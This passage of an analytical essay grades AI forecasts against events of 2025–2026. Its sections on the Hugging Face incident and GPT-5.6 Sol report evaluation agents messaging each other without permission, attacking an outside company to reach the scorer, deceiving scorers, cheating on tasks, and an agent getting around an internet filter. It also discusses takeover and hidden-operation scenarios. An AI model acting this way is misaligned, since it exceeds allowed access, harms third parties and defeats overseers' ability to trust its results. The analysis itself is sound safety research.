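The bet is much weaker evidence about either man's wider theory. Christiano wrote beforehand that it mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He expected AI to progress smoothly in areas where many companies were investing heavily, but few had invested in proving theorems, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He also thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. He first suggested that a win for Yudkowsky should double the weight people gave to Yudkowsky's views relative to his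 own. After a commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote and largely withdrew it.

Another commenter gave gold a 30% chance, on a hunch that it would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, the result favours that commenter over Yudkowsky by 30/16, or nearly two to one, though the commenter offered no theory of AI. A third commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet but thought their reasons probably differed from his. The result is evidence for anyone who gave a high probability, whatever their reasons.

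Christiano said in advance how a gold medal would change his broader views. His probability of a "hard" takeoff, meaning a sudden one, might rise from 30% to 50%. Moving from odds of three to seven to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. Combined with his overall 8% probability of gold, this implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff would be hard and 6% if it wouldn't, so he thought it unlikely either way.

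How the AI won also matters, because a win by a specialised program would have revealed little about AI in general. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition explained that the problems vary from year to year, and that in a lucky year a program specialised in geometry and certain kinds of equation could get close to gold. But *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the system had not relied on "narrow, task-specific methodology". That makes the result more relevant to the larger argument. However, neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had given a probability that an AI would win gold without such a methodology, so nobody can score them on that.

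### Sudden or gradual?

The larger argument goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected that once an AI could improve its own design, a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought useful AI would require many separate innovations and a lot of knowledge, which firms would trade and copy, so no project would get that far ahead. But he too expected fast change, and thought the world economy might one day double every month or faster. So they disagreed at least as much about how concentrated the change would be as about how fast it would be.

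In a 2018 essay, Christiano made takeoff speed measurable by calling a takeoff slow if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At a more familiar 3%, it takes about 23 years. He expected a slow takeoff, with companies already making a lot of money from weaker AI.

This definition can settle the dispute only after growth has exploded. In the discussion of the olympiad bet, Yudkowsky named several things that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than his own, including a four-year doubling before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but saw a practical difficulty. Yudkowsky could win only once the end was too close for four more years of growth, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

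Another of Yudkowsky's examples was an AI company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect that either, at least until people had faced the danger of misaligned AI. He suggested $1 billion training runs as a weaker test and said worldviews are more often "modestly undermined" than falsified. But Yudkowsky gave no probability for $1 billion runs, so they can't count for or against him now.

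The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about how concentrated AI development is. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading companies are only months apart. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning tens of billions of dollars a year while people still directed AI research. This outcome was likely on Hanson's and Christiano's views, and less likely, though still possible, on Yudkowsky's 2008 view that a small team with the right insights might be enough. A reader might put the two probabilities at 80% and 40%, which would favour the gradual view by two to one.

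A defender of the sudden view could answer that it concerns only what happens after AI takes over AI research, and that both probabilities should be 80%. This is partly fair, because Yudkowsky's argument made self-improvement the trigger from the start, so the lack of an explosion before that point doesn't count against it. But he also expected a small team, and that prediction has done badly, since the leading systems come from companies with enormous data centres. Hanson also expected something that hasn't held up, which was that engineers would copy human brains into computers before anyone designed an AI of human ability. Brain copying is still far behind. Each part of a theory needs its own likelihood ratio, because one part can succeed while another fails.

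The most informative evidence in the near future should be how much AI speeds up AI research. On the gradual view, the speedup should pass slowly through values such as 1.5x, 2x and 3x before it reaches 10x, while on the sudden view it could stay low and then jump. The estimates available in August 2026 disagreed too much to show either pattern.

### Do language models weaken the old warnings?

One of the older arguments for expecting dangerous AI was that human values are hard to write down. In a 2007 essay on wishes, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes by whatever means it finds. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. He also wanted her alive, along with countless other things he hadn't thought to mention, and nothing would lead a machine without his values to provide them.

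A modern language model would readily identify what was wrong with the explosion, and OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits fairly well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett asked whether this should change the views of people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. He argued that human values had proved easier to specify than the old argument suggested, since people could now consult a model that approximated them. Many readers thought he was saying that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values, so he added a note at the top denying that he meant this.

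GPT-4's answers have a different likelihood ratio for each claim in this dispute. Both sides had expected a sufficiently advanced AI to understand human values, so the ratio for that claim is close to 1.

They differ more on whether people could get a usable description of human values from an AI too weak to be dangerous. The old argument made this seem unlikely. One participant in the discussion conceded this, recalling a belief that only a superintelligence could extract such a description, and that by then it would be too late to use it. GPT-4 is real evidence for Barnett on this point.

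The remaining claim is that an AI that understands human values won't necessarily act on them. GPT-4's answers hardly test this claim, because a system trained to give answers people approve of would give them whether or not it cared about what they describe. MIRI's defenders consider this the central problem, and Barnett agrees that it is a separate question from whether an AI understands human values.

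Defenders also reply that an approximate description of our values may work in everyday cases but fail when a powerful AI searches through millions of plans for the one that scores highest under it. That search is likely to find a plan that scores much better than it should. The 2007 essay already contained this idea, since the machine found a solution that no person would have considered. But the claim that such a description isn't exact enough is weaker than the claim that we can't get one.

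Researchers could test the smaller claim by having a strong AI search for the plans that a language model rates most highly, then asking people what they think of those plans. If people approved of them about as often as they approve of ordinary highly rated plans, the defenders' reply would be much weaker. If many of them were horrible, Barnett's usable description would be much less useful than it looks.

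### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation became an unplanned test of whether AI acts on the rules it understands. Thousands of AI agents were supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One stopped another from emailing a stranger to ask for access, because that would be manipulating a real person. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, so understanding a rule wasn't enough to make them follow it.

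In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander calls the incident a textbook case. He had co-written AI 2027, which argued that training a model to predict text teaches it to imitate people, while later training on tasks gives it goals based on success. AI 2027 came out more than a year before the attack, so its account isn't hindsight. The main rival view was that language models have no goals and will behave well if companies train them to play a helpful character. An attack lasting days on an outside company was very unlikely on that view, so the likelihood ratio strongly favours Alexander's side.

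The ratio is much closer to 1 when the rival theory relies only on the details of how the agents were trained and tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns: cheating to get higher scores, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Training had rewarded some of the probing and cheating. OpenAI thinks the agents began communicating because it had trained them to work together in other settings. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. An engineer who knew this might have expected trouble without any theory about superintelligence.

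Other critics reject talk of goals. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the models had no autonomy or intent and that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Brussels university VUB, also objects to describing the agents as if they were people. She wants a better reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training.

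Khlaaf's explanation, poor isolation, accounts well for why the agents could get out, but not for why they tried. Dooms explains why they tried, and her explanation is close to the theory she seems to oppose. When theorists say that an AI has an unintended goal, they often mean only that its training rewarded something its designers didn't want and that the AI now finds new ways to get that thing. This doesn't require the AI to have feelings or a will.

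### What were the agents after?

If the agents did have goals, at least three accounts of those goals are possible. Each agent may have wanted to pass its own task. The agents may have learned a general habit of cooperating with other agents. Or they may have had a lasting aim of their own beyond the test, such as survival or power. The table gives rough judgements of what was likely under each account.

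| Finding | Own score | Habit of cooperation | Lasting aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that had the answer kept trying to fool the scorer | Likely | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Some agents risked failing their own task to help others | Unlikely | Likely | Fairly likely |
| Agents tried to deceive the scorer far more than people | Likely | No clear prediction | Unlikely |
| Agents didn't copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems | Likely | Likely | Unlikely if they had the chance |

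The first finding was that the agents had found a way to work out the answers, but believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer. This corrected what most people had believed. Alexander and Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, had both assumed in July that the agents were looking for an answer key. According to OpenAI, the version of the scorer it was using didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

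METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. An attacker could have several motives, and 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it gave a misleading picture. The figures are good enough to show that the scorer mattered most, but not to measure the other motives precisely.

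A reassuring interpretation is that the models took forbidden routes to the goal they had been given but pursued no other goal. In the terms reported by ndurner in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, they would be "means-misaligned" and not "ends-misaligned". The post also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who points out that cheating on a test doesn't imply instrumental convergence, the predicted tendency of capable agents to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their final goal.

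The agents' treatment of the scorer fits this interpretation well, but their sacrifices for one another don't. An agent that wants only to finish its assigned task has no reason to give up its chances so that strangers can finish theirs. A learned habit of cooperation explains these sacrifices without assuming that the agents have a lasting aim. Their interest in credentials is a limited form of resource-seeking, though most of it could have been useful for the test.

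*On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the agents didn't copy their own weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, to computers outside OpenAI. This counts against a drive to survive only to the extent that the agents could have copied their weights and had a reason to, and they wouldn't have needed to if they expected their runs to continue.

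In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that the July incident felt more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. A commenter suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. Both interpretations made the incident likely, so we can't use it to tell which is right. Cotra's forecast might help, but it is about what agents will be capable of, so it could still be right if nobody finds a hidden operation by then.

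She also listed five things she had got wrong, including the number of agents, their motives and their willingness to help each other. She has thought about misaligned AI for longer than almost anyone, and still didn't foresee the form it took. The general theory implied that some incident was likely, but its supporters shouldn't claim the details as successful predictions.

People also disagreed about how much the incident should change anyone's mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander finds it hard to understand people who were surprised. He thinks the incident was the most ordinary thing to expect, so he learned little from it. But someone who had thought such an incident unlikely should be surprised, and should now put more trust in theories under which it was likely.

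Alexander also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the limited damage as reassuring. He replies that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain. Suppose the first incident had an 80% chance of being mild if the danger will grow and a 95% chance if it won't. A mild incident would then be about 1.2 times (95/80) as likely if the danger won't grow. Alexander is right that this is weak evidence, but it slightly supports Cowen's view.

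### Clarification or rescue?

People on every side of these disputes have explained after the event what their theory meant. Such an explanation is a clarification if the author had already stated the limit, or if opponents had understood the theory that way. Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI winning silver or bronze wouldn't change his views, because he considered that much more likely than gold. It was therefore reasonable for him to keep his views when an AI reached silver standard in 2024. If he had drawn the distinction only that summer, it would have deserved little weight.

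By this standard, MIRI's defenders are clarifying when they distinguish between an AI understanding human values and caring about them, because the distinction appears in the older writings. But anyone who became worried partly because values seemed impossible to specify now has less reason to worry, and should be somewhat less worried unless other evidence has filled the gap. Giving up the argument while keeping all the confidence that came from it would be a rescue.

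A theory's supporters can also switch between a broad and a narrow meaning of the same phrase. If "pursuing unintended goals" covers every system that cheats for a higher score, the theory was already well supported a decade ago. OpenAI recalls a boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Under this meaning, the Hugging Face incident shows that the problem has grown with the systems' abilities, but it adds little evidence that the problem exists. If the phrase means ambitious, lasting goals that would lead an AI to seize power, the incident would be important evidence, but the agents' behaviour mostly fits a narrower interest in the test. Supporters would be rescuing the theory if they used the broad meaning to claim that the prediction came true and then the narrow one to say how dangerous this is.

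Critics can do the same. If Khlaaf means that better isolation would have contained the agents, the test is whether agents escape from well-built systems. If Khlaaf also means that the agents have no goals, their failure to escape wouldn't confirm it, because good isolation would also stop an agent with goals. Observers would need to check whether agents keep trying to get out.

Alexander's account also needs to be stated more precisely. He says the goals operate on several levels, so that an AI wants to succeed at its current task, to repeat whatever training rewarded and to gain generally useful abilities. Almost anything the agents did would fit at least one of these. He could make the account testable by naming behavior it makes unlikely, such as an agent with plenty of time and computing power honestly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up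 among the causes of the incident. It could give agents the impossible tasks again in a secure system, this time with an easy way to report failure. The July attack would look more like a product of the test's design if most agents used that option, while Alexander's account would gain support if most kept looking for ways to cheat.

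## Why models and observations drift apart

A forecast can miss even when the modeller chose sensible inputs and equations. The measure used to judge it may change after publication, AI may start to improve in a new way, or people may anticipate what is coming and act differently. Overlooking these causes can lead a grader to blame a model for a faulty test. But a modeller who invokes them too freely can excuse almost any miss, so it matters what evidence of each cause appears in the record.

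### When the number changes but the AI doesn't

The clearest sign of a measurement problem is a result that changes when the AI system hasn't. In January 2026, METR expanded the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. Some results changed a lot, as the first two rows of the table show. All values are 50% horizons.

| System | One value | Another value | Reason for the difference |
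|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | Mainly the new tasks |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | Mainly the new tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 7.2 hours | Leaving out the public tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 71 or over 270 hours | Treatment of cheating |

The new tasks lowered older models' measured time horizons and raised newer ones', which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Mixing results from the old and new tasks overstates growth. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones, but dividing Opus 4.5's new result by GPT-5's old one gives 2.3. The AI Futures Project adjusted for the new tasks before it graded AI 2027's time horizon predictions.

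The way METR turns test results into a horizon also matters. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart.

Strong models sometimes fail trivial tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In March an analyst at METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The modelling mistake that METR fixed that month had a similar effect to the failures, because it made every curve slightly too flat.

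These problems are worst for the strongest systems, because few test tasks are near the limit of what they can do. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had been timed with people completing them, so METR estimated the length of the rest. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

The scoring rule can decide whether a forecast looks accurate, as it does with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270.

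Sol came out 141 days after Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon. From that starting point, METR's long-run trend predicts a horizon of about 20 hours for Sol, and its trend since 2024 predicts about 36. Sol's horizon was below both predictions under the usual rule and above both under either of the other rules.

METR calls none of the three values robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the AI will do the work, but it probably understates what Sol could do if it tried honestly. METR based its judgement that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to assess a model's risks, but it means the judgement can't also be used to test the trend.

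In a note for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon method's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision. The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

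A forecaster should therefore prefer to be graded on growth, though METR's January revision showed that growth also depends on the choice of tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a sampling bias that could make the doubling time itself wrong.

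### How much does the SWE-bench audit excuse?

AI 2027's worst benchmark prediction was for SWE-bench Verified, and forecasters in the AI Digest survey overestimated the same score. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. The Decoder reports, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

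That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 418, or 83.6%. AI 2027's forecast of 85% and the survey's median of 88% were both above that ceiling.

The ceiling can account for much more of the survey's error than of the scenario's. The survey's forecast for the end of 2025 was 7.1 points too high, and 4.4 of those points lie above the 83.6% ceiling. AI 2027's forecast for mid-2025 was 10.5 points too high, but only 1.4 of those points lie above it. The best system at that time scored 74.5%, so it still had many valid problems left to solve.

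Both figures probably make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. A correct solution can pass a faulty test if it happens to match the details the test requires, so the real ceiling is higher. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores without improving ability. AI 2027's forecast therefore remains a clear miss. The survey's miss is weaker evidence about coding ability, because much of it may come from the test.

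This kind of failure is easiest to spot when scores on one test level off while scores on others keep rising. A modeller can reduce the risk by forecasting several tests of the same ability and stating how the claim should change if one of them turns out to be broken.

### Clean tasks and real work

A valid test can still measure the wrong thing. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

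The trial is old evidence about what AI can do, and METR's later study found a small speed-up. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which modellers often use as inputs. By October 2026, some Anthropic employees were estimating in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, considered these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the company's overall progress, which is a different measure from the speed of individual work, had roughly doubled in pace.

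Success on real work is also much lower than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for research tasks inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he says the AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high.

Some of this gap comes from a difference in units. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's and Google's figures refer to experts who know their projects well and might work up to ten times faster. AI 2027 predicted time horizons in METR's units and warned that real work could differ. The rest probably comes from the messiness of real work.

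Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in March the company's agents completed 23% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. At that level of reliability, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Both results could be right if agents are getting better at long tasks but still fail unpredictably on short ones. Researchers may also give harder work to agents as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

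In November METR published a new set of tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A forecasting model that extrapolates from coding tests could therefore predict progress in coding well and still be wrong by years about research that needs judgement.

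### When AI starts to improve in a new way

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly by training them with more computation and better data. A model then used roughly the same computation for each word of an answer, however hard the question was. Beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, companies used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, so users could get better answers by paying for more computation while the model worked. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is 89 days, compared with 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

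A model fitted to the earlier period couldn't have shown the change. Suppose ability depends on two kinds of computation:

ability = a × log(training computation) + b × log(computation per answer)

Suppose ability equals *a* times the logarithm of training computation plus *b* times the logarithm of computation per answer. If computation per answer hardly varied before 2024, data from that period fit equally well whether *b* is zero or large, so they can't be used to estimate *b*. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and the logarithms are to base 10, a hundredfold increase in computation per answer raises ability by one unit, as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. A forecaster who tracked only training computation would miss this gain.

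People could still foresee the change by thinking about causes rather than fitting a trend. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario described language models reasoning step by step, and Davidson's takeoff model allowed weaker AI to make up for its limitations by using more computing power when it runs.

A change of regime can be recognised when a model fits well up to some date, then misses repeatedly in the same direction on several measures whose definitions haven't changed. A wrong growth rate, like the one Cotra used for algorithms, instead produces errors from the first year.

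Part of the apparent break in 2024 could come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems moved through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, when the trend seemed to speed up.

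It can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, which is slower than every 89 days but much faster than every 196. Two models are a small sample, but both were well past the easy stretch.

Another change may now be under way because AI is helping to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computation hadn't caused this, and estimated very roughly that 80% of the speed-up came from using AI.

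If that is right, AI's help alone raised Anthropic's overall pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In AI 2027, algorithmic research is 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026, which makes overall progress only about 1.45 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore be ahead of the scenario on the measure where AI 2027 had done worst a year earlier.

There are good reasons not to rely on this yet. METR acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The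 AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs much more concrete evidence.

A new regime should also show up at other companies and on tests that Anthropic didn't choose. If it appears only in Anthropic's index, the better explanation will be that Anthropic is catching up or that the index overstates its progress.

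### When people react

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry turned the trend into a schedule by publishing roadmaps of what chipmakers and their suppliers would need to achieve, and by when, to keep up. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that sustaining the two-year doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

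Moore's law was accurate for decades partly because companies worked to make it accurate. Someone who thought the steady trend was a property of silicon would have expected it to continue without the extra researchers it required. The same could happen with AI, because compute-based models increasingly shape investment, as Sarma and colleagues note. If investors read that ten times more computation will bring a certain ability, and pay for that computation, the forecast of higher spending will come true whether or not the ability arrives. When people cite a forecast as a reason for what they do, that is a sign that it is succeeding in this way.

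Warnings can have the opposite effect. AI 2027 includes a slowdown in only one of its two endings, in late 2027, but companies began to hold back more than a year earlier. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one type of training for its newest models for two weeks and, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

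In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent got around an internet filter. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies and governments had withheld models before. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that a US export-control directive was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public in June.

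Most of these pauses were reactions to incidents, and they can't explain much of AI 2027's lag. Its 65% grade covered 2025, before any of the pauses. About 74 weeks passed between the scenario's publication and the start of September 2026, so even if all AI progress had stopped for two of those weeks, the average pace would have fallen by only about 3%.

The pauses also haven't produced a visible slowdown since. METR was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, during and after that company's pause, and still found faster progress than in earlier years. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of coding agents, measured at list prices, was 62% higher in October than in September, so the September pause was too short or too narrow to reduce overall agent use. In November Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, called for a pause until safety and security are much better,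 which implies that the companies had not already stopped.

The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. If that time replaces work on new abilities, progress could slow later without anyone announcing a pause.

Withholding models also distorts the record, because public tests no longer show what companies can do. Anthropic had earlier published a speed-up of 1.7 for its own progress, but METR's figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anyone who grades predictions using only public systems will record a delay that may not exist inside the company.

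A grader should attribute a missed prediction to people's reactions only if they can name the decision, its date and the work it stopped. The slowdown should also begin after that date and be larger at the companies that paused than at those that didn't.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Some forecasters account for reactions by making their forecasts conditional, for example on AI progress continuing "as fast as technically feasible". In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that if nobody acts to slow AI down, he would be surprised not to see something close to fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. He adds that a pause, or an agreed limit on the pace, would delay it.

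Conditions like this can make a forecast more useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who are given a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether their own choices would change it. They recommend asking how timelines would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements.

A conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong if its condition isn't met. Read strictly, the condition "as fast as technically feasible" is never met, because companies always have limited money and spend some time on safety. A forecaster could therefore blame any such delay for a missed prediction and never have to say the model was wrong.

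A better condition is one an outsider can check. For example, it could require that no leading AI company suspends training of its most capable models for more than eight weeks in total before the end of 2028, and that no government limits the size of training runs. The forecast would then still apply after the two-week pause in August 2026.

The forecaster should also say how likely the condition is to hold and what they expect if it fails. Suppose someone gives the condition a 70% chance, and gives automated AI research by the end of 2028 an 80% chance if the condition holds and 30% if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%. If a long pause breaks the condition and the research isn't automated by the deadline, the 80% forecast is void, but the 65% forecast still counts and has a squared error of 0.42. Graders can also score the 70%.

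Even a well-stated condition, such as "if there is no pause," can bias a track record. Pauses are more likely when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so the forecasts that can still be scored will come disproportionately from futures in which AI was slower or better behaved. A forecaster who was right about how fast AI could advance would look too aggressive if judged only on those forecasts. This is another reason to publish the overall probability.

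A condition can excuse a missed forecast only if the forecaster stated it before the result. If a forecaster wrote in 2025 that a long pause would void the forecast, and one happens, the forecast should be treated as void. Someone who first mentions pauses in late 2026, after events have fallen behind the predicted schedule, has made a new forecast, and the old one's grade should not change.

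## Revising a model and deciding how much weight it deserves

A new forecast doesn't change how accurate the old one was, but readers still have to decide which to believe. Members of the AI Futures Project publish new dates every few months, usually with reasons. Those dates moved later during 2025, earlier in the spring of 2026 and much earlier that November.

### Later, then earlier

The table shows the median AGI forecasts of two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The figures up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Both men moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier in April, and the last row subtracts that amount.

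| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men had made much bigger changes before. Probabilities that Kokotajlo gave in 2018 implied a median of roughly 2070, and by the end of 2020 his median was about 2030. Lifland went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

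In 2025, Lifland moved his dates later, largely because of repairs to the model. He moved them in July after correcting the errors that critics had found, and after METR reported that AI tools had slowed developers down. He moved them again in November because of early results from the project's new model. Kokotajlo changed his date in August after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In November he said that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario.

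Several newspapers then exaggerated the delay. They compared a median from the new model with 2027, the year the authors had considered most likely when they wrote in 2025. The authors' medians had been later than 2027 from the start. Some newspapers also mistook Lifland's settings, which the project's website showed by default, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

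In April 2026 the revisions changed direction, and both forecasts moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's coding staff, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The August update changed the dates only slightly but added two new ways to calculate them. The update's preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those guesses, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The other new method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

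Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its November report on Anthropic. They now focused on when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. Lifland's median went from about 2030 to 2027. The authors also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

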